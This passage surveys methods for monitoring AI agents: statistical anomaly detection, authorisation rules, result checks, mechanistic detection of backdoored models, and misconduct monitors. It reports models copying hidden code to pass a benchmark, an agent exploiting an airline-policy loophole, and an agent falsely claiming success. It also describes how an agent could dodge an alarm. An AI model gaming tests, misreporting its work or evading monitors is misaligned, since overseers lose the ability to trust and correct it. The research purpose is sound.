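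A baseline can also become outdated as soon as the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that comparing the new version with the old one's baseline can produce spurious alarms or "a false sense of coverage". It proposes suspending the agent, discarding the baseline and building a new one from fresh validation runs before the agent resumes work. This is safe but disruptive if new versions come often. The company using the agent could shorten the interruption by running the new version on a stored set of tasks before switching to it.

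Different models can make very different mistakes on the same tasks. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on computer-generated escape rooms, using five models, with every agent in a team running on the same one. DeepSeek-R1 always chose a correct puzzle to attempt next but got 54% of the steps that involved observing a clue wrong. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong puzzle 34% of the time but failed at fewer than 2% of the clue observations. A monitor whose baseline came from one of these models would be poorly suited to the other.

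### Using statistics only to choose what to read

In Google's service, a statistical outlier alone doesn't count as a finding. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses fast statistical and machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second reasons about the trace of each flagged session "to differentiate complex business logic from unauthorized action", then gives a verdict and a plain-language explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and the values the agent passed to them.

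The year-end data agent would probably do better under this system. The number of queries would still get its session flagged, but the second layer could compare the queries with the instruction to close the accounts and find that they matched.

Google's service analyses sessions without slowing the agent down, so its verdict may arrive after the agent has acted. The second layer examines the sessions that the first layer flagged, so a harmful session with ordinary statistics may never reach it. Google Cloud gives no error rates for either layer.

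*LumiMAS* (2025) provides some evidence on how well a second check of flagged behaviour works. It placed a classifier after an anomaly detector for teams of AI agents, and the classifier cut the rate of false flags by about 60% on average. But the classifier also misclassified some deliberate manipulation as hallucination, which is when a model makes something up by mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how many false flags and how many true flags a second stage removes. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-flag rate, and 1% of runs are bad. Its precision is about 15%. If a second stage removes 60% of the false flags and no true ones, precision rises to 31%. If it also clears a third of the correctly flagged bad runs, precision is 23%, still above the original 15%, but recall drops from 90% to 60%.

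### Learning from good runs

Researchers often train a monitor only on runs that are known to be harmless. *Skynet* (2026) does this and sets its threshold at a high percentile of the harmless runs' scores. With 1,000 harmless runs and a target false-flag rate of 1%, the threshold would be at about the tenth-highest score. The share of live runs flagged can then rise when more runs are bad or when honest work changes, which could not happen if the monitor always flagged the top 1% of live runs.

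*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested how well such methods distinguish good runs from bad ones. The good runs came from two public collections, one of which covers work such as banking and telecoms. Advani made the bad runs by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good ones.

Advani first treated bad runs as outliers, computing an embedding for each step, averaging the embeddings over the run and looking for runs with an unusual average. This failed because averaging dilutes the wrong steps. If one step out of ten is 10 units away from normal, the average moves by only 1 unit, which is easy to confuse with ordinary variation between tasks.

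Advani reported results as F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* in the formula 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The best outlier detector reached 0.69. Training a model to recognise which plans belong with which tasks raised the score to about 0.82. The final version, Trajectory Guard, scored 0.92. It also learns to reconstruct the sequence of steps in good runs, and it flags a run as suspicious if it reconstructs that run badly.

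We can calculate how many good runs a monitor flags from its recall, its precision and the number of good and bad runs in the test, but not from its F1 score alone. The test had 1,000 good runs and 836 bad ones made by GPT-5. Isolation Forest, one of the outlier detectors, had 70% recall, so it flagged about 585 bad runs. Its precision was 43%, so it raised about 1,361 flags in total. The other 776 flags were on good runs, a false-flag rate of 78%. The same calculation gives the other rates in this table, and the precision formula gives the last column.

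| Method | Recall | Precision in the test | False-flag rate | Precision if 1% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 70% | 43% | 78% | 0.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | 71% | 45% | 73% | 1.0% |
| Variational autoencoder | 57% | 86% | 8% | 7% |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 94% | 5% | 16% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 98% | 93% | 6% | 14% |

The second method draws a boundary around the ordinary runs, and the third learns to compress and rebuild them. Since 46% of the test runs were bad, a monitor that flagged runs at random would have had 46% precision. Isolation Forest's precision was slightly lower, so a flag from it was, if anything, weak evidence that the run was good.

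Trajectory Guard is far better, but at a 1% base rate about five in six of its flags would still be false. That may be good enough for choosing which runs a person or a stronger model should read. It took about 32 milliseconds per run, compared with more than half a second for the language models that Advani used as judges, so it could check every run with little computing time.

Precision also fell on runs of more than ten steps, and the F1 score was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps but 0.87 for those of eleven or more. Advani explains that the model compresses every run into 128 numbers, whatever its length, so it reconstructs long valid runs badly and they look anomalous. This monitor is therefore more likely to flag an honest agent when its task is long, and agents now often work on tasks with far more than eleven steps.

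The artificial bad runs make the test less informative. In one, an agent changing a customer's phone plan also checked for scheduled maintenance on the phone company's towers. The test counts this as a wrong step, although a careful human assistant might do the same. Advani also tested two outside collections of failed runs and caught 86% of the runs in one and 92% in the other, but neither included good runs on which to measure false flags.

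Ma and colleagues ran a broader comparison on their escape rooms. A program generated the puzzles, so it could also determine whether each action was right or wrong, and no one had to judge whether the action looked odd. They tested 25 detectors and measured how likely each was to score a random wrong action higher than a random right one.

| What the detector learned from | Best result |
|---|---|
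| No labelled examples | 60% |
| Correct actions only | 70% |
| Labels for 5% of the wrong actions | 80% |
| Labels for all training examples | 88% |

Detectors that had to rely on deviation did much worse than those that had been given examples of mistakes. The detectors averaged 51%, no better than chance, at spotting when an agent had chosen the wrong puzzle to work on next. Detectors without examples of mistakes were often worse at finding the errors that ruined a puzzle than those that turned out not to matter. Ma and colleagues suggest that a fatal mistake can look plausible when the agent makes it.

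*ClawGuard* (2026) tries to detect hijacked agents from the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off as it runs. Detectors trained only on normal activity failed because the agents' legitimate skills varied widely and many attacks resembled ordinary work.

### A benchmark with no honest outliers

Developers can only find out how a monitor treats honest outliers if the test set contains some. The benchmark that Liu and colleagues built contains none by design. They began with 37,625 expert runs on tasks such as mathematics, programming and web browsing, and kept the 34,436 that a checking model approved as normal examples. They then damaged a step in each one and had a language model continue from there, which produced 31,742 anomalous runs to pair with the originals.

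The anomalies come in three kinds. In the first, the agent fails at the task because of faulty reasoning or a wrong action. In the second, it continues when the task is impossible or already finished. The third is inefficiency, which Liu and colleagues define strictly. They count a run as anomalous if any shorter run would have achieved the same outcome.

Under that definition, an agent that makes a backup before changing a file is anomalous if the change would have worked without one. An agent is also anomalous if it tries a reasonable approach that fails and then succeeds with another. The benchmark's actual examples in this category are loops and pointless detours, which are easier to call faults. But the benchmark has no examples of a correct run that takes an unusual route, so a monitor that flags every new method could get a perfect score.

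Their own monitor, a small language model trained on these pairs, reached an F1 score of 82%, compared with 70% for the best untrained model. It also scored 83% on a kind of task it had not seen in training, controlling an agent in a simulated physical environment, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of approved runs. However, the normal runs in that test were still approved expert runs, so the score doesn't show how the monitor would treat a better solution that no expert had thought of.

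### Alarms calibrated on successful runs

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used success as the baseline. Its agent attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. It completed 290 and failed at 71. In 64 of the failures it still claimed to have succeeded, so asking the agent how it had done was of little use.

The CURA monitor tracks six signals while the agent works, including the number of tokens, phrases such as "going in circles", and how far the timing and the changes on the screen depart from those of successful runs. At each step it combines the signals into a score *S*, which is higher when the run looks less like a success. It then adds *S* − 0.5 to a running total, as in the CUSUM charts that researchers tried on the death rates of Harold Shipman's patients.

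The alarm threshold in the main test was about 17. A run that scored 1.5 at every step would add one point each time and set off the alarm after 17 steps. A single strange step would rarely be enough, which protects an agent that does one unusual thing and then carries on normally.

Kumar and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, separate from those used to train the monitor. They chose a threshold for which a statistical test gives 95% confidence that no more than 10% of successful runs will set off the alarm. This method needs no examples of failure. It also lets operators choose the false-flag rate in advance, which few monitors allow.

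The alarm went off in 30 of the 71 failed runs (42.3%) and 19 of the 290 successful ones (6.6%). It typically caught failures 31 steps before the end. On runs that weren't used to set its threshold, it caught 41% of failures, compared with 34% for a simpler alarm that only counted tokens. About 61% of its flags were right, but a fifth of all the runs in this test had failed. If only 1% had failed, about 6% of the same alarm's flags would have been right.

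The guarantee covers only false flags, and only while successful runs continue to resemble the ones used for calibration. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one and left the alarm threshold unchanged, the false-flag rate tripled because the stronger planner's successes didn't look like the old ones. Operators can restore the guarantee by recalibrating, but they first need a new set of runs that somebody knows to be successful. Until they have one, the monitor is likely to keep flagging successful runs because they differ from the old ones.

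CURA also misses many failures. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but only 22% in the web browser and none in the media player or in documents. The missed runs were mostly short and uneventful, and ended with the agent confidently claiming success. In one document task, the agent showed no irregular behaviour and carried out its plan correctly, but the plan assumed the wrong formatting.

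Some results show the effects of different responses to a flag. Stopping every flagged run, with the alarm set to a 10% false-flag rate, saved 28% of the tokens but cut the share of completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some agents that look stuck eventually succeed. Letting a stronger model review flagged runs and correct the agent worked better. With a more sensitive alarm, this rescued 23 of 70 failures. When Kumar and colleagues reran the 46 successful tasks that the same alarm had flagged, eight failed, so the net gain was 15 tasks. Some of those eight may have failed by chance rather than because of the intervention.

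All these figures concern honest mistakes. Kumar and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to deceive anyone, but they warn that an agent trying to avoid the alarm could keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases. The monitor would then catch an honest agent that was struggling more easily than a dishonest one.

### Comparing agents with each other

Some monitors compare the agents in a team. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns from the interactions of teams in which every agent behaves normally, then cuts the links between agents with high anomaly scores and the rest of their team. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) summarises the theme of a team's conversation and treats an agent as anomalous if its messages depart from that theme. This method could catch an agent that an attacker has given a different goal, but it could also flag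 the one agent that has noticed a problem the others missed, much as a monitor that compared doctors in a chain of pill mills would flag the only honest one.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare whole groups of agents and leave the judgement to people. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different sets of tasks. The method has four steps:

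1. Split every trajectory into single actions, and have a language model summarise what each action did and why, leaving out details such as file names.
2. Turn the summaries into embeddings and place them on a flat map, so that similar actions lie close together.
3. For each point on the map, take how densely one group's actions are packed there and subtract the average density for the other groups.
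4. Show a reviewer the areas where the difference is largest, so that the reviewer can read the actions and decide whether anything is wrong.

Suppose 5% of one model's actions fall in a certain area, compared with an average of 1% for the other models. That area stands out, even though the actions in it may be common for that model. An ordinary outlier detector looks for isolated points, but an agent that has found a way to cheat may use it repeatedly, which forms a dense cluster. Zhong and colleagues tested an alternative that looked for actions unlike those of the other groups but ignored whether they formed a cluster. It did worse on all three of their test sets, even after they tuned it using the right answers.

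The most useful discovery came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must recreate code removed from a software project. The map showed a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the project's version history. The benchmark's creators had left the original code in that history, and the model was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell.

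| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test probably had 16 tasks. If so, the smaller drops are only two tasks each and could partly be luck. MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks out of eight, and the reviewers had also read the actions in which it copied the code.

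Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching one that was clearly misbehaviour. Their method reduced this number by a factor of between 6 and 23 compared with picking actions at random. On Commit0, the reviewer would reach clear misbehaviour at the first action on the list instead of about the sixth. On the other two test sets, it was about the fourth instead of the 91st, and the third instead of the 29th. These figures apply only if the reviewer is already looking at the right group and there is misbehaviour to find. They don't measure how long a reviewer would spend on harmless clusters in a set of runs where nothing was wrong.

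There would probably be many such clusters. Zhong and colleagues write that "many distinctive patterns reflect legitimate strategy differences", and give the example of a model that prefers another way of debugging. They therefore don't report precision or a false-flag rate, and their tool never labels an action as misbehaviour. An honest outlier takes the reviewer a few minutes to check, and the agent keeps running.

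A reviewer also has to know enough to recognise what the map shows. Reading a project's version history is a normal part of programming. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an example from another benchmark of this kind of copying, it called the action a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the loophole.

The comparison also depends on the groups behaving differently. A fault that appears in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and a fault that every group shares doesn't stand out. At least five models had benefited from the history in Commit0, and the cluster was visible because MiniMax-M2.5 used it much more than the others. If they had all copied equally often, copying would have looked normal on the map.

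## Judging an AI agent's new action on its merits

In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo made a move that few professionals would have considered. According to Google, AlphaGo's model of human play estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move, move 37, helped AlphaGo win the game, and it won the match 4–1. Lee won only the fourth game, after playing a move that was just as improbable.

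A monitor that compared each move with human play would have flagged the most admired move of each player. It would also have flagged a blunder that no competent player makes, with nothing to distinguish the two kinds of move. AlphaGo could tell them apart because it did more than imitate people. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* explains that one part of the program selects moves, having first learned from thousands of expert games, and another predicts the winner. AlphaGo could therefore choose a move that people seldom play if it expected the move to help.

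Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Most of the work that companies give to AI agents has neither, so even careful people can disagree about whether a new action was a good one.

### An unexpected answer on an airline test

One such disagreement concerns τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra in which an AI agent serves simulated customers while following a company's written policies. The airline policy allows flight changes in every class except basic economy, and it lets all customers, including those in basic economy, change cabin. When a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket needed to fly two days later, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flights.

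The test scored this as a failure because the expected outcome was a refusal. The grader compared the agent's result with that outcome, not with what other agents did, so this was not outlier-based monitoring. But the effect on an honest agent with a new idea was much the same, because a solution the test's designers hadn't thought of counted as wrong.

Anthropic published two readings of the case in November 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and presents it as the kind of creative problem solving that customers want. It also acknowledges that finding a way around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

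Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the longer technical document, describes the upgrade less favorably, as a loophole that led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent", and distinguishes following the letter of an instruction from following its spirit. It also reports that the model sometimes moved the customer back to a cheaper cabin afterwards, and that it found a second loophole, which was to cancel the booking and make a new one. The model's written reasoning suggested sympathy for the customers. It wrote "This is heartbreaking" when one had to reschedule after a death in the family.

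Which reading is right depends on why the airline forbids the changes, and the policy didn't include a reason. If the airline wants people to pay for flexibility, a customer who upgrades and stays in the better cabin has paid, and the airline may have no reason to object. Upgrading for a moment and then downgrading again is much harder to defend. If the airline wants basic economy passengers to keep their original flights whatever they pay, both kinds of upgrade defeat the purpose of the rule.

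Anthropic then tried a more explicit policy, which said the aim was to prevent any path to a change, not just direct ones, and the behaviour disappeared. This is some evidence that the model had been trying to help within the rules as it understood them, because an agent determined to get its way would have had a reason to keep looking for another way. It doesn't show that the model had previously missed the policy's purpose.

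Anthropic also corrected the airline test and sent the fixes to its creators.

| Model | Original airline test | Corrected airline test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 looked equally good on the original airline test but are ten points apart on the corrected one. Loopholes account for only part of the change, because the corrections fixed several faults in the tasks and the grading. Anthropic advises against using the original test to compare models.

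To judge an action like the upgrade without knowing how rare it is, a reviewer could ask whether the agent had permission, whether the result is correct, and whether the agent reached it for the right reason.

### Was the action authorised?

An action is authorised if the person in charge has allowed it, directly or through a rule. Most monitors that check authorisation use rules such as "a payment needs an earlier approval". These rules can flag a lot of honest work even though they don't measure deviation.

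Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five such rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. Some runs contain a planted instruction meant to make the agent work for an attacker. The rules required approval before an agent deleted something, switched off a protection, moved money, sent data out or changed a setting. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks that used planted instructions, but also 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

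If 1% of an agent's runs were successful attacks, only about 2% of these flags would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues consider a false-flag rate this high acceptable for choosing what a person should review, but not for blocking actions.

| Rules | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| All five rules, banking tasks | 97.4% | 79.2% |
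| All five rules, travel tasks | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Payment rule alone, banking tasks | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment rule with a check on the payee, banking tasks | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The main fault was in the records. Every AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which sets the task at the start. The user cannot approve anything later, so a rule that flags payments without approval flags every payment. In banking, the attackers and the honest user both want the agent to move money.

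Other records do contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline test. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, and in 52.5% of the runs the customer explicitly gave permission first. The same five rules might work much better on these runs, but the runs contain no attacks, so nobody can use them to measure recall.

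The last row of the table shows the effect of using more information. When an agent pays a supplier's invoice, for example, the changed rule flags the payment only if the payee never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent had already looked up. This cut the number of flagged harmless runs from 11 to 6 out of 25 and lowered recall from 79.2% to 70.0%. The estimate from 25 runs is rough, but when Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the change removed 75 false flags.

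The improved rule still flags anyone who pays a new supplier. This is a smaller version of the hospice doctor's problem, because an honest first payment and a fraudulent one both go to an account that isn't in the records. Confirming the payment with the user would settle most of these cases but cause a short delay.

Another set of experiments, in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), compared a rule based on whether data has changed with a rule based on what makes an action safe. Suppose an agent sees that a batch of data has passed its quality checks and decides to publish it, but another program updates the batch's record first. The update might be a routine note for auditors, or it might report that the batch has now failed a check. The experiments tested several ways of deciding whether to let the agent's action go ahead, using 16 operations of this kind on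 a real database.

| What blocks the agent's action | Harmless cases blocked | Listed dangers blocked | Unlisted dangers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system since the agent looked | 100% | All | 3 of 5 |
| Any change to the same record | 80% | All | 3 of 5 |
| Failure of a stated safety condition | 0% | All | 0 of 5 |

The third check judges the action on its merits. It made no mistakes on the conditions its designers had listed, but it missed all five dangers they had left out. The two cruder checks caught three of those five simply because something had changed, but they also blocked most or all of the harmless work.

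Stated conditions also let a monitor explain why it stopped an agent, which makes the agent much more likely to change its plan. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models 1,839 cases in which the check had rightly blocked an action and trying again would still have been unsafe. The models tried again 48.2% of the time when told only that the record had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of it, but only 1.6% of the time when told which condition had failed and its current value.

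An action can be permitted and still be unwise. An agent with full authority to delete old files may still delete the wrong ones. A written policy also permits whatever its wording allows, so Opus 4.5 could follow the airline's rules and still defeat what may have been their purpose.

### Does the result check out?

Some results can be checked without knowing how ordinary the method was. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. If an agent writes a formal proof of a conjecture that has been open for decades, using an argument unlike any before it, a program called Lean can check every step.

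Lean accepts a proof if each step follows from the earlier ones and the rules of logic, regardless of how many mathematicians have used the same argument. A monitor that compared the agent's proof with past proofs might flag it as extremely unusual, but that would be irrelevant once the proof passed.

Programmers can similarly use tests, and accountants can check whether the books balance. A company can also let an agent make its change on a copy of a database and inspect the copy before the agent changes the real one. These checks let an honest outlier clear itself without having to find peers.

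A check covers only what somebody wrote into it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. The proof also doesn't show what else the agent did, such as whether it used computers without permission. Software tests have the same weakness. In the Commit0 benchmark, models that copied missing code from a project's history could pass the tests with working code, even though they were supposed to write it themselves.

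It is also hard to judge a new action before its result is known. Nobody could confirm the value of move 37 when AlphaGo played it. By the middle of the game, AlphaGo rated its own chances highly, but the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Even the win didn't quite prove the move was good, since a player can win despite a bad move. Waiting for the result does no harm in Go, but when an agent is about to send a large payment or erase a backup, someone has to decide beforehand whether to allow it. The agent's own confidence is poor evidence because a mistaken agent may be confident too.

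There is no check for much of the work that matters. No program can confirm that an agent gave a customer the right advice, and the airline test's designers had to decide for themselves what the right answer was.

### Did the agent do it for the right reason?

An agent can reach a correct result in a way that will fail next time, or for a purpose its user would object to. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to catch this by flagging an output when the model produced it by a different internal process from the one behind outputs that people already trust, even if the output itself looks ordinary.

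Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of a model that labels pictures. It might label a picture "aeroplane" because it has recognised an aeroplane, or because the picture contains a small checkerboard pattern that somebody secretly trained it to associate with that label. Hidden behaviour of the second kind is called a backdoor. If the picture does show an aeroplane, the label is right in both cases, so checking it can't show which of the two caused it.

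The simplest detectors use the model's activations, the numbers that its internal parts produce as it processes an input. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of trusted examples and record the activations in one layer of the network.
2. Calculate the average of those activations, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much each one varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together.
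3. For a new input with activations *x*, calculate how far *x* is from the average, allowing for that usual variation.

The measure in the last step is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

With only two activations that each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes

distance = √((*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²))

where *a* and *b* are the two activations and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, so the two nearly always rise together. An input that gives 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1, which is unremarkable. An input that gives 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9. Neither activation is extreme by itself in either case, but in the second case they have moved in opposite directions, which hardly ever happens on the trusted examples. A real layer has thousands of activations, and the same formula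 applies to all of them at once.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other detectors on models deliberately given two ways of answering. The models were meant to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained the name Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, capital cities, city populations and several other subjects. The detectors learned from the Alice answers to easy questions, then had to pick out the Bob answers to harder questions.

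The results depended heavily on the model and the task. Among detectors with a reported average on both models, the best had a 94% chance of scoring a random Bob case above a random Alice case on Mistral 7B, but only a 79% chance on Llama 3.1 8B. This detector had the advantage of seeing the unlabelled test cases in advance. Detection was generally easier on arithmetic. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 80%, and many were close to chance.

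With Mistral, the same detector scored 93% even on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. A monitor that read only the answers could not have told them apart, so this is the study's best evidence that looking inside a model adds information.

A detector can pick up a difference unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors on the original version of the test were only detecting whether the name was Alice. They used 16 names for each way of answering, trained the detectors on four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on names left out of training. With Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, this made detection no better on all but one task, and often much worse.

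A prompt with an unfamiliar Alice-like name is an honest outlier. The model is answering as well as it can, but the prompt contains something new and harmless that can change the activations. A detector that has learned only what familiar good answers look like inside the model may have trouble distinguishing this from a change in how the model reasons.

Using several detectors together may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were easy for one method were usually easy for the others. The Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a common alternative. They concluded that the methods may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better tests.

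### Matching a new case to trusted ones

Keenan and colleagues use functional attribution, which finds trusted examples that depend on the same parts of the model as the new case, instead of comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how each change affects the model's loss on the trusted examples and on the new case. For the new case, they compute the loss against the model's original answer. If two cases rely on the same internal process, a change that raises the loss on one should also raise it on the other.

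Suppose four changes give a trusted example losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A new case with losses of 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, so the two probably share a process. A case with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0 with the same example. The method flags a new case if it has low correlations with all the trusted examples.

On image models with backdoors, the method averaged a score of 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a defence stops attacks without harming the model's normal performance. On language models, a randomly chosen backdoored case had at least a 98% chance of looking more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one, for every type of backdoor tested.

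These results are much better than those of Johnston and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of anomaly, so they don't show how the methods would compare on the same test. Backdoors are also artificial. Researchers use them because they have no reliable way to produce a model that develops bad reasons by itself, and it is uncertain whether a detector that finds planted behaviour will also find behaviour that arises naturally.

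In early tests, Keenan and colleagues' method also detected pictures of a kind that the model had never been trained on. They present this as a strength, but it is the more worrying result for an honest outlier, because such a picture may be completely harmless. However, the different kinds of anomaly formed separate clusters when the researchers mapped the correlations, so an investigator might be able to tell an unfamiliar picture from a backdoor after the method flags it.

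Both methods measure whether the model's reason is usual, not whether it is good. An agent that finds a new kind of proof may need a process that no trusted example uses. A model can also do harm through ordinary reasoning, and its internal process would then look normal. Information from inside the model can distinguish an honest case from a dishonest one that looks identical from outside, but only if the two differ internally and somebody has examples good enough to show which is which.

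### Looking for described misbehaviour

A monitor can also read an agent's trajectory and look for specific misconduct, such as hiding a failure from the user or getting around a restriction. The monitor is usually another AI model given a written description of what to look for. Unlike an anomaly detector, it isn't designed to flag an agent merely for working in an unusual way.

OpenAI runs a monitor like this on the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026, the company reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, and that people reviewed what it flagged. That is at most one such alert for every 10,000 trajectories. The best anomaly detector in Advani's tests flagged about 5% of good runs, a rate that would produce half a million false flags in 10 million good runs. A small team can read 1,000 trajectories carefully,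 but not half a million.

The low number of alerts doesn't establish the monitor's recall. If the monitor had missed misbehaviour in 1,000 other trajectories, the number of alerts would be the same. Estimating recall would require auditing a random sample of the trajectories without alerts. Planting known examples of misbehaviour would take less work, but it would measure recall only for the kinds that somebody had thought to plant.

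Like the safety conditions that Zheng and colleagues tested, descriptions cover only misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of. Deviation can help fill this gap. Staff can use a tool such as Hodoscope to find unusual clusters of actions, read a few, decide whether the behaviour is acceptable, and add a description if it isn't. The monitor then looks for that behaviour in every run, however common it has become, and doesn't flag agents that are unusual for other reasons.

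The wording of the description a monitor is given matters as much as the wording of the airline's policy did. A monitor told to look for broken rules would probably pass Opus 4.5's upgrade, since the model broke none, but one told to look for attempts to defeat a rule's purpose would probably flag it. A human reviewer would then have to ask the airline what the rule's purpose was.
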